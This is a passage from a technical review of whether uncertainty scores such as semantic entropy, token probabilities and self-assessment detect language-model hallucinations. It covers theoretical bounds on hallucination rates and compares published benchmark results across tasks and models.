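Errors like these gave researchers good reason to expect a link between uncertainty and hallucination. If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability over the plausible dates. With an even spread over 365 days, every date has a negative log-probability of 5.90. Ten sampled answers will all differ about 88% of the time, and semantic entropy is then 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in many training documents, so a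 model can put nearly all its probability on one date, which brings both scores close to zero.

### Why models guess

Models answer even when they lack a fact partly because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large collection of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) discusses a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people write such sentences. But if a model makes up a whole sentence of this kind, it is almost certainly false. To predict text well, a model must therefore give some probability to statements for which it has no evidence. Writers also rarely stop halfway through a claim to admit that they have no idea, so the model learns to finish the claim.

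Developers could correct this in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them from doing so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for declining, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

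They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question, giving one point for each correct answer and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong one. At *t* = 0.9, an error loses nine points, so an answer with an even chance of being right loses four points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%.

A model's guess reads just like a fact it has learned, but the probabilities behind the wording may show doubt, and a score computed from them could warn the user. By the same argument, scores become less useful if developers teach models to decline when unsure, because the uncertain guesses disappear from the answers. Kim and colleagues make this point about newer models, arguing that most of the remaining errors express no doubt and are the hardest to detect with output-based scores.

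### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and Vempala turned part of this argument into a theorem about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. For example, what a stranger ate for lunch is arbitrary, but 17 < 252,395 is not, because it follows from rules that a model can learn. The theorem gives a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models, which depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data.

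Facts that appear only once in a collection of documents indicate how much is still missing from it. Suppose ten documents state one fact each. One fact appears four times, another three times, and three facts appear once. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next document will contain a new fact as the share of documents whose fact appears nowhere else, here 3 in 10. The estimate is unreliable for ten documents but accurate for millions.

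In its simplest form, the theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 99% that

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents. Suppose that half of a million documents contain a fact that appears only once, and that false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates in at least 49% of the statements of this kind that it generates.

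Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability *z* also have an average probability of *z* in the text from which its training data came. Calibration in this sense depends on how often people write a statement rather than how often it is true. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements at least about as much probability as that source of text does. Because the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

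The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every document contains at most one fact, that all the training data are true, that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging world, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most importantly, it assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala note that people with predictable eating habits would violate this last assumption, and that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. They also prove a version of the theorem that allows limited differences between unseen statements.

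Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to training data that include "I don't know". In their setting every question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, and at least *k* wrong ones. For birthdays, *k* is 364. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{k} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

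Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s*, the singleton rate, is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the training data. The term δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It takes the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/364 and compares their total probability under the model with their total under the true distribution.

If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million. The birthdays that appeared once only help to estimate how many questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. The errors need not be about the birthdays that appeared once. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate barely above the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly exact for large *N*.

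Neither theorem is about detection, although the proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the model's probability as a kind of detector. The test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and labels a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. The model's error rate is at least about twice the share of statements that this test misclassifies, apart from small corrections and miscalibration. A model whose probabilities cannot separate true from false must therefore make errors. But a real detector has to catch the false statements that the model itself writes, not random ones. A model that puts a fifth of its output on one false statement would still pass the test almost perfectly, because that statement would rarely appear among the random ones.

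Calibration rules out a model of this sort. A model that knows 80% of the birthdays in question and answers 1 January with certainty for everyone else makes confident errors in almost 20% of its answers. Its δ is also almost 0.2, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem thus supports the picture of scattered guesses only for calibrated models, but uncalibrated models can hallucinate too. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, they prove that a model with innovation hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone would not prevent this as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. The result does not show whether the model scatters its false statements widely or repeats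 a few of them.

The bound also does not predict some well-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that article references appear on authors' web pages and in several indexes, so few should occur only once. Models still invent references, perhaps because they lack the capacity to store them all. The theory also does not cover errors that a model copies from false training data. A model trained on the same falsehood many times may repeat it with little uncertainty.

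### Uncertain answers and wrong answers

The case for the link mostly supports the claim that uncertain answers tend to be wrong. Detecting hallucinations requires the converse, that wrong answers tend to be uncertain. These are different conditional probabilities, and Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{uncertain})\,P(\text{uncertain})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

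A perfectly calibrated model, whose confidence matches how often it is right, can still make many of its errors with high confidence. Suppose such a model gives 900 answers with 95% confidence and 100 with 50% confidence. The confident answers contain 45 errors and the uncertain ones contain 50. The uncertain answers are ten times as likely to be wrong, but a system that flags only those answers misses 45 of the 95 errors.

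The same model may be confident more often on easier questions. The table compares the first case with one in which 980 answers have 95% confidence and 20 have 50%.

| | 900 at 95%, 100 at 50% | 980 at 95%, 20 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 45 | 49 |
| Uncertain errors | 50 | 10 |
| Share of uncertain answers that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Share of wrong answers that are uncertain | 53% | 17% |
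| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The model makes fewer errors in the second case and is still perfectly calibrated, but its confidence now reveals only one error in six. Calibration determines how often answers at each confidence level are wrong, but not how many answers fall at each level, so a large group of fairly safe answers can contain most of the errors. Kalai and Vempala give the extreme example of a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. These forecasts are calibrated but useless for picking out the wet days.

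An uncertainty score can still work well if most of a model's errors are guesses among many possible answers, as with the birthdays. The share of such errors has to be measured in actual models, because neither theorem determines it.

### How the claim widened

Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim for semantic entropy to arbitrary errors. They excluded consistent errors from false training data, cases in which a model "lies" to obtain a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They consider it unhelpful to group these mechanisms under the word hallucination. Their paper's title nevertheless refers to detecting "hallucinations", so a reader who sees only the title could easily miss the restriction.

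Some later work changed the restriction slightly. For example, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also separates arbitrary errors from hallucination in general, but it attributes the arbitrary errors to missing knowledge, which it predicts will produce inconsistent answers. This reasonably describes the three birthdays, but it does not fit the model that always falls back on 1 January, which lacks the same knowledge and answers consistently.

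The survey by Kang and colleagues goes much further. Their definition of hallucination covers contradictions of known facts, invented facts, departures from the user's instructions, conflicts with a supplied text and faulty logic. They cite Kalai and colleagues for the finding that models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when uncertain, and conclude that uncertainty is a "natural basis" for detecting hallucinations. But that conclusion depends on the converse, that models tend to be uncertain when they hallucinate, and the converse would have to hold for a much wider range of errors than Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers.

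They also offer a more specific argument, based on a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variety in the data, for example when a question has several good answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and Kang and colleagues consider it closely tied to hallucination. In one common formulation, the two add up to the total:

$$H(p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})) = \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\bigl[H(p(y \mid x, w))\bigr] + I(y, w \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

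Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, *w* is one possible setting of the model's parameters, *H* is entropy and *I* is mutual information. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that remains on average once the parameters are fixed. The second is the epistemic part, which grows when parameter settings that fit the training data disagree about the answer. If all these settings give the same wrong answer with certainty, both terms are zero. Most scores in use come from a single trained model, so they do not separate the two parts.

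Kang and colleagues limit their survey to question answering. Their experiments use standard question-answering data, so they test a narrower range of errors than their definition covers.

### What researchers assume and what they test

Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-based papers from ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on machine learning and language processing, to find out how common it is to treat uncertainty and hallucination as the same thing. They found that 23% of the papers treat detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty, though this includes papers that acknowledge the difference but do not act on it. Another 11% use uncertainty as a proxy for hallucination.

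The remaining 66% are harder to interpret. Before counting, Kim and colleagues removed every paper that defines hallucination as unfaithful or inconsistent output and grouped these with papers that treat all errors alike. Their full list has 25 papers that make the distinction, 11 that use uncertainty as a proxy and 55 that treat all errors alike. Elsewhere they add the 66% to the 11% and report that 77% of methods rely on uncertainty to detect hallucinations or use it as a proxy. That figure is too high because the larger group includes data sets such as RAGTruth, which contains no uncertainty scores. Only the 11 papers, which include INSIDE, are direct evidence that researchers use uncertainty as a proxy. The audit also leaves out work without "hallucination" in the title and work published in other venues, including the semantic entropy paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which appeared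 in *Nature*.

In their author survey, 23 of 24 respondents wanted researchers to make the distinction, but only four had made it in their own work. The respondents answered before seeing the hypotheses. However, the sample is small, and "uncertainty" here covered both expressed uncertainty and uncertainty scores. An author can also believe uncertainty and hallucination are different and still use one to predict the other, just as a doctor takes a fever as a sign of infection.

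Kim and colleagues have a stake in the result because they argue for their own definition of hallucination and built the audit's categories around it. Under the most common definition in their sample, used by 36 of the 91 papers, any factual error is a hallucination. They consider this definition a mistake, but someone who wants to catch every false answer may have good reasons to prefer it.

Researchers who build detectors have tested the link between uncertainty and error on factual questions, rather than just assuming it. Most of the papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed compare uncertainty scores with the correctness of answers. These comparisons test whether wrong answers tend to be uncertain, because every confident error lowers the AUROC.

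Agnimo and colleagues nevertheless write that researchers often take the link for granted. They are concerned that most of these tests did not apply an explicit criterion for hallucination, and a score that detects one kind of failure may not detect another. Success on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a score will detect an unsupported detail in a summary.

The theory gives little basis for expecting uncertainty to reveal errors in such a summary. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about a supplied document, since a system could compare its output with the text and discard any errors. The missing-fact argument also doesn't imply that a model misstating a document must spread its probability over several guesses, because the correct information was in its input.

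## How strong is the link for short factual questions?

The argument from missing facts fits closed-book questions best, which a model has to answer from memory. Uncertainty scores detect wrong answers to these questions fairly well. In the best-known test, by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, which means a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one about four times in five.

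Two of their examples show why uncertainty scores suit short factual questions. When asked which European country has fado as its national music, Llama 2 Chat 70B answered Portugal in every sample. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, it first described the protein as a regulator of a signalling pathway, and further samples mentioned the cell's skeleton, cell division and lipids. The reference answer is a lipid transfer protein. A question like this normally has one right answer, so samples that contradict each other can't all be right. Short answers also leave little room for rewording, so most differences between samples are differences in meaning.

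Semantic entropy still sometimes flags correct answers. For example, it flagged the model's correct answer about when BSkyB's digital service launched because the grouping step treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as two meanings. Questions with several acceptable answers can also cause false alarms.

### Asking models what they know

Some of the earliest evidence came from self-assessment. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The first tests used multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. A letter is a single token, so the model can't split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first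 US president". Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

For open questions, the researchers used P(True) on answers sampled at temperature 1. The tasks were TriviaQA, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming and story completion. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, generally better in larger models, and accuracy rose when the researchers kept only answers with a P(True) above 0.5. Showing the model several of its other samples before it judged one also helped. However, the models tended to give their own answers too high a P(True). Worked examples in the prompt corrected this mainly by improving calibration, and improved the AUROC less.

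Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, a score called P(IK), for "I know". A model trained to do this on trivia could partly predict which maths, programming and story tasks it would get right, but its scores on those tasks were poorly calibrated. To test whether the score only measures how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the score seems to reflect, at least in part, the particular model's knowledge.

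### Semantic entropy on thirty combinations

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. The models were Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (maths word problems). The models did not see the passages that normally accompany SQuAD questions. The models answered in whole sentences averaging about 96 characters, and the score used ten samples per question.

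Averaged over all 30 combinations, the results were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples and alternative answers in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the strings, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, as Kadavath and colleagues had found.

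Answers here were labeled only as right or wrong, and Farquhar and colleagues compared their labels with human judgments. They describe 0.79 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, because the wrong answers also include repeated errors, which it is not designed to find. That is fair for their purpose, but 0.79 is the relevant figure for a user who wants to catch every wrong answer, and the missed errors may be the ones that matter most. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic".

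Farquhar and colleagues also infer that arbitrary errors probably make up a large share of the total, because the probe did worse than semantic entropy even though a probe can in principle detect repeated errors as well. This is suggestive, but the probe may have been a poor one, since other probes have extracted information from hidden states that was not apparent from samples.

### How much sampling adds

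Farquhar and colleagues left the simplest alternative, the probability of the answer itself, out of their main comparison. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, complain that many studies omit it even though it is hard to beat on short outputs. Their benchmark compares nearly 30 uncertainty scores under the same conditions on question answering, translation, summarization and biographies.

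TriviaQA is the most relevant part here. Two base models without instruction tuning each answered up to 2,000 questions after seeing five examples. The reference answers average about four tokens. A separate model, AlignScore, graded how well each answer agreed with the reference. The table gives PRR over the first half of rejections, so the values are not comparable with AUROC.

| Score | Stable LM 2 12B | Mistral 7B |
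|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SAR | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Degree score, using entailment | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.14 | −0.14 |

SAR, which tied for first place on Mistral, combines sampled answers with token probabilities. It raises the probability of each sample if other samples resemble it:

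$$U_{\text{SAR}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Bigl(p'(y^{(k)} \mid x) + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j \neq k} g(y^{(k)}, y^{(j)})\,p'(y^{(j)} \mid x)\Bigr)$$

Here *K* is the number of samples, *g* is the similarity of two answers, τ sets how much the other samples count, and *p′* is a probability with the tokens weighted as in TokenSAR. Like the graph scores, SAR uses how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups.

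The best sampling-based scores beat sequence probability by 0.07 on one model and 0.04 on the other. Semantic entropy did slightly worse than sequence probability on both. For answers this short, a developer who can read token probabilities therefore gets most of the benefit without generating additional answers.

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, which helps little when their wording hardly varies. Vashurin and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models, treating them as if only their text were available. One score was 1 minus the share of samples that matched the most common string, ignoring meaning. With GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, this score and semantic entropy both had a PRR of 0.57. For the chat versions of Stable LM and Mistral, grouping by meaning raised the PRR by only 0.02 and 0.03.

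Answer length probably explains much of the difference from the results of Farquhar and colleagues. Vashurin and colleagues sorted the outputs of both base models by number of characters, pooling all the question-answering, translation and summarization tasks:

| Characters in the output | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Degree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
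| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

An answer of average length in the study by Farquhar and colleagues would fall in the last row, where semantic entropy performs much better than sequence probability. The rows also differ in their mix of tasks, since some tasks produce much longer outputs than others. But we would expect this pattern if longer answers allow more paraphrases.

Bouchard and Chauhan found a similarly small advantage for sampling. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each answered 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 15 further samples per question. The table shows Gemini's results on NQ-Open and PopQA, the two benchmarks with factual questions and free-text answers, using the best scorer of each type. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, recall is the share of right answers that the scorer accepts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All values are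 averages over five test splits.

| Scorer | NQ-Open precision | NQ-Open recall | NQ-Open F1 | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Judge model | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Weighted combination | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

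Sampling beat token probabilities on all six benchmarks, by between 0.01 and 0.07. These gaps may slightly overstate sampling's advantage, because the first row reports the best of six scorers, chosen after seeing the results, and the second row the best of only two. On NQ-Open, the best token score was the probability of the least likely token in the answer, but the same score ranked near the bottom on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

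The combination is a weighted average of the individual scores, with weights that Bouchard and Chauhan tune on labeled answers. Its F1 exceeded the best single scorer's on only one of the six benchmarks, but it was always among the top two. This consistency can help a developer who doesn't know in advance which scorer will be best.

F1 can look good even when a system can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemini got 28% of the NQ-Open questions right, so a system that accepted every answer would have a precision of 0.28, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.44. The judge's F1 of 0.48 is barely better.

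### Why self-assessment did worse

Self-assessment did much worse in both comparisons than in Kadavath and colleagues' tests. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that their base models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, were too small to detect gaps in their knowledge. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because four of the six models that Farquhar and colleagues used had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and P(True) still averaged 0.698 over the six. Farquhar and colleagues' prompt was much like Kadavath and colleagues', with worked examples and alternative answers. The judge in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests was given only a question and an answer, and it had only three ratings to choose from, so many answers received the same rating.

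GPT-4o-mini did better. When Vashurin and colleagues asked it, in a separate turn after its answer, to state its confidence as a percentage, that confidence had a PRR of 0.55 on TriviaQA, close to semantic entropy at 0.57 and the best graph scores at 0.60. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, so a model picks from a few letters and has little room to vary its answers. On MMLU, one form of stated confidence reached 0.44, while no score based on samples exceeded 0.32.

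### What a user gains

Bouchard and Chauhan raised Gemini's accuracy on NQ-Open from 28% to 63% by keeping only answers that their best sampling scorer gave a confidence above 0.6. This is a large improvement, but it requires the system to decline at least 56 of every 100 questions. Only 28 of every 100 original answers are right, so a set that is 63% right can contain at most 44 answers. More than a third of the answers the system keeps are still wrong.

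The precision and recall in the table give a fuller picture for a less strict threshold. Applied to 1,000 NQ-Open questions, they work out roughly as follows:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 179 | 101 |
| Wrong answers | 172 | 548 |

The scorer rejects about three quarters of the wrong answers and more than a third of the right ones. If it only sorted answers into accepted and rejected, its AUROC would be 0.70. The full score also ranks answers within each group, which would normally bring the AUROC somewhat closer to the 0.79 of Farquhar and colleagues. An AUROC in this range is high enough to help decide which answers a person should check first, but too low to treat every accepted answer as true, at least when the model is wrong as often as Gemini was here.

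Results are better on SVAMP, where filtering by token probability raised accuracy from 70% to 85% and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88. But SVAMP tests arithmetic, so these results provide little evidence about errors on facts the model doesn't know.

### Old questions and old models

All these tests grade an answer by whether it agrees with a reference, so they count misconceptions and outdated facts along with hallucinations. PreciseWikiQA, the set of Wikipedia questions by Bang and colleagues, comes closer to testing for hallucination. Automatic grading also makes mistakes, which can favour some uncertainty scores over others.

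TriviaQA dates from 2017 and NQ-Open from 2019, years before the models in these tests, so the models' training data may well include some of the questions and their answers. Memorised answers are usually right and get low uncertainty scores, which would raise the AUROC on the benchmark without helping on questions that users think of themselves.

None of the models above came out after 2024, and newer research doesn't always use newer models. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, ran 116 experiments on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SVAMP with eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, most of them versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. They explain the choice partly by limited computing resources and partly by the growing use of small models on phones and in companies. Their method first estimates how unstable each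 sample's probability is and flattens the unstable ones. It then groups the samples by meaning and replaces the usual entropy with

$$U(x) = -\log \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(C_m)^2$$

They report consistent improvements in AUROC over earlier methods, including semantic entropy. Like semantic entropy, however, this score is zero when the model repeats the same error in every sample.

Results from small models may not carry over to stronger ones. A stronger model can make fewer mistakes and still have a lower AUROC if a larger share of its remaining mistakes are confident ones, which uncertainty estimates are more likely to miss.

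## Does the link hold across different kinds of hallucination?

Most tests on short factual questions label answers only as right or wrong. Agnimo and colleagues examined whether the same uncertainty scores still track hallucinations when the term is explicitly defined, and when that definition changes. Their study, published in May 2026 and since revised, covers 46 scores, four tasks and three open-weight models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat.

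The scores detected wrong answers to short factual questions moderately well, as in earlier studies. Most did worse on the other three tasks. When the models answered from a supplied text, many scores, including semantic entropy, averaged higher for supported answers than for hallucinated ones.

### The four tasks

One task tests intrinsic hallucination using RAGTruth, a collection of human-annotated answers that six models gave based on supplied texts. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations in such answers, lists the models as three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Agnimo and colleagues took 1,959 answers from each of their three models and counted an answer as hallucinated if the annotators had marked any part of it.

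The other three tasks, from Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark, test extrinsic hallucination. Language models write most of the questions and grade the answers. One of them, PreciseWikiQA, asks for short facts from Wikipedia pages. Testers can generate new questions for each run, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which applies HalluLens to a different type of language model, generated 5,000 questions. Agnimo and colleagues used 2,000 per model and left out questions the model declined to answer.

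LongWiki consists of open-ended questions about Wikipedia topics. A program splits each answer into separate claims, and a judge model checks them against retrieved passages. NonExistentRefusal uses questions about things that don't exist, such as the Storyhouse bookstore. HalluLens creates some of the names by mixing parts of real ones, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Nemo generate the rest. The model should respond that it has no information about any such thing.

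| Task | When an answer counts as hallucinated | Who decides | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Some part has no support in the supplied text | People | 57–67% |
| PreciseWikiQA | It disagrees with the answer from Wikipedia | Judge model | 86–93% |
| LongWiki | It scores below 0.5 on a mix of support and amount of information | Judge model | 74–89% |
| NonExistentRefusal | It treats the invented thing as real | Judge model | 83–96% |

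The ranges cover the three models. There were so many failures that few good answers remain for comparison, which makes the AUROC estimates less precise. Llama-2-7B answered only 130 of the PreciseWikiQA questions correctly and declined only 72 of the questions about invented things.

### Results by task

The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. The last row uses only the number of tokens in the answer, with no measure of uncertainty.

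| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Degree score, using contradiction | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
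| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Token count alone | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability is the only score in the table that stays above 0.6 on every task, with an average of 0.67. Semantic entropy averages about 0.56, lower than token count at 0.62. The best score for each task reached only 0.69 on RAGTruth, 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.65 on LongWiki and 0.73 on NonExistentRefusal. These four figures are somewhat inflated because the best score for each task was chosen after the results were known.

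Semantic entropy scores 0.42 on RAGTruth, which is worse than chance. If we pick one hallucinated and one supported answer at random, the supported one has the higher entropy 58% of the time. A system that sent the highest-entropy answers to a human checker would find fewer hallucinations than one that chose at random.

A developer could reverse such a score, but would need labelled answers to know when to do so. Reversing semantic entropy would raise its AUROC on RAGTruth to 0.58 but lower it on PreciseWikiQA to 0.32. Mahalanobis distance, which compares an answer's hidden states with those of reference answers, would reach 0.73 on RAGTruth if reversed, higher than any unreversed score. This probably reflects answer length much more than uncertainty. The method averages hidden states over all tokens of an answer, and averages over many tokens vary less, so long answers tend to lie closer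 to the centre of the reference answers. In RAGTruth, long answers also contain more hallucinations.

### Changing the task and changing the model

To find out whether a good score on one task is also good on another, Agnimo and colleagues ranked the scores by AUROC and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This measure takes every pair of scores and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

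$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they agree on the order of half the pairs of scores. For a fixed model, the average τ between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55 to 57 of every 100 pairs kept their order. A developer who picked a score for its results on trivia questions would therefore have little reason to expect it to be among the best for summaries.

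For a fixed task, the average τ between models was higher: 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. The model therefore still matters a good deal on RAGTruth, as the AUROC values show:

| Score on RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Average negative log-probability of new samples | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
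| Semantic entropy | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Token count | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Sequence probability works well for Mistral-7B but is barely better than chance for Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size. Self-assessment, which repeatedly asks a model whether its answer is true and takes the share of yes replies, gives an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-2-13B but is uninformative for the other two models.

Unreliable labels alone don't explain these differences. Agnimo and colleagues also tested AlignScore, which compares the answer with a reference text and doesn't measure uncertainty. Its AUROC on RAGTruth averaged 0.71 and varied little between models. The labels therefore contain information that a program can detect for all three models, but sequence probability detects it reliably for only one.

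The reason the task matters so much is harder to identify, because the tasks differ not only in the kind of hallucination but also in answer length, where the answers come from and who labels them. Agnimo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes these effects. The low τ between tasks is good evidence that results for one application don't carry over to another, but much weaker evidence that intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations show up differently in a model's uncertainty.

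### Answer length

Token count predicts hallucination on RAGTruth as well as the best uncertainty score does, because longer answers contain hallucinations more often. For Llama-2-13B, the share of hallucinated answers rises from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth. The labelling rule contributes to this, since a single marked span makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. If every sentence had the same independent 10% chance of containing an unsupported statement, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would count as hallucinated.

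A score that grows with length can therefore look like a hallucination detector. For Llama-2-13B, sequence probability, which is a sum over tokens, has an AUROC of 0.63, and perplexity, which uses the average, has only 0.35. The useful part of the sum therefore seems to be mainly its length. (The low value for perplexity may be partly an effect of length as well, if the tokens in long answers are easier to predict.)

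To test this, Agnimo and colleagues divided each model's RAGTruth answers into five groups by length and computed AUROC within each group. The AUROC for token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, which confirms that the grouping removed most of the differences in length. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability remained informative for Mistral-7B, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups. For both Llama models, the AUROCs of these two measures fell to chance or below.

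They conclude that length alone doesn't explain the performance of every score. That is true for Mistral-7B, but for the Llama models the same check removes nearly all the evidence that token probabilities reveal unsupported statements in these answers.

AttentionScore's AUROC for Llama-2-13B rises from 0.50 among the shortest responses to 0.77 among the longest, but Mistral-7B shows no such trend. The implementation also adds up the attention weights of the input tokens, so a longer input raises the score too. RAGTruth mixes summaries, business descriptions and answers to questions. If one of these types has both longer inputs and more hallucinations, AttentionScore could do well just by reflecting the type of response. Grouping responses by length doesn't rule this out.

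The same check wasn't possible for LongWiki and NonExistentRefusal because most answers stop at or near the generation limit. For example, 99.45% of Llama-2-13B's LongWiki answers reach the 256-token limit.

### Contradictions and unsupported additions

RAGTruth allows a cleaner comparison between kinds of hallucination because its annotators marked contradictions of the supplied text separately from additions that the text does not support. Only the definition of an error changes, while the answers, models and scores stay the same. For each definition, the table gives the highest AUROC among the 45 scores in this comparison.

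| Answers that count as hallucinated | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| With a contradiction | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| With an unsupported addition | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| With both | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

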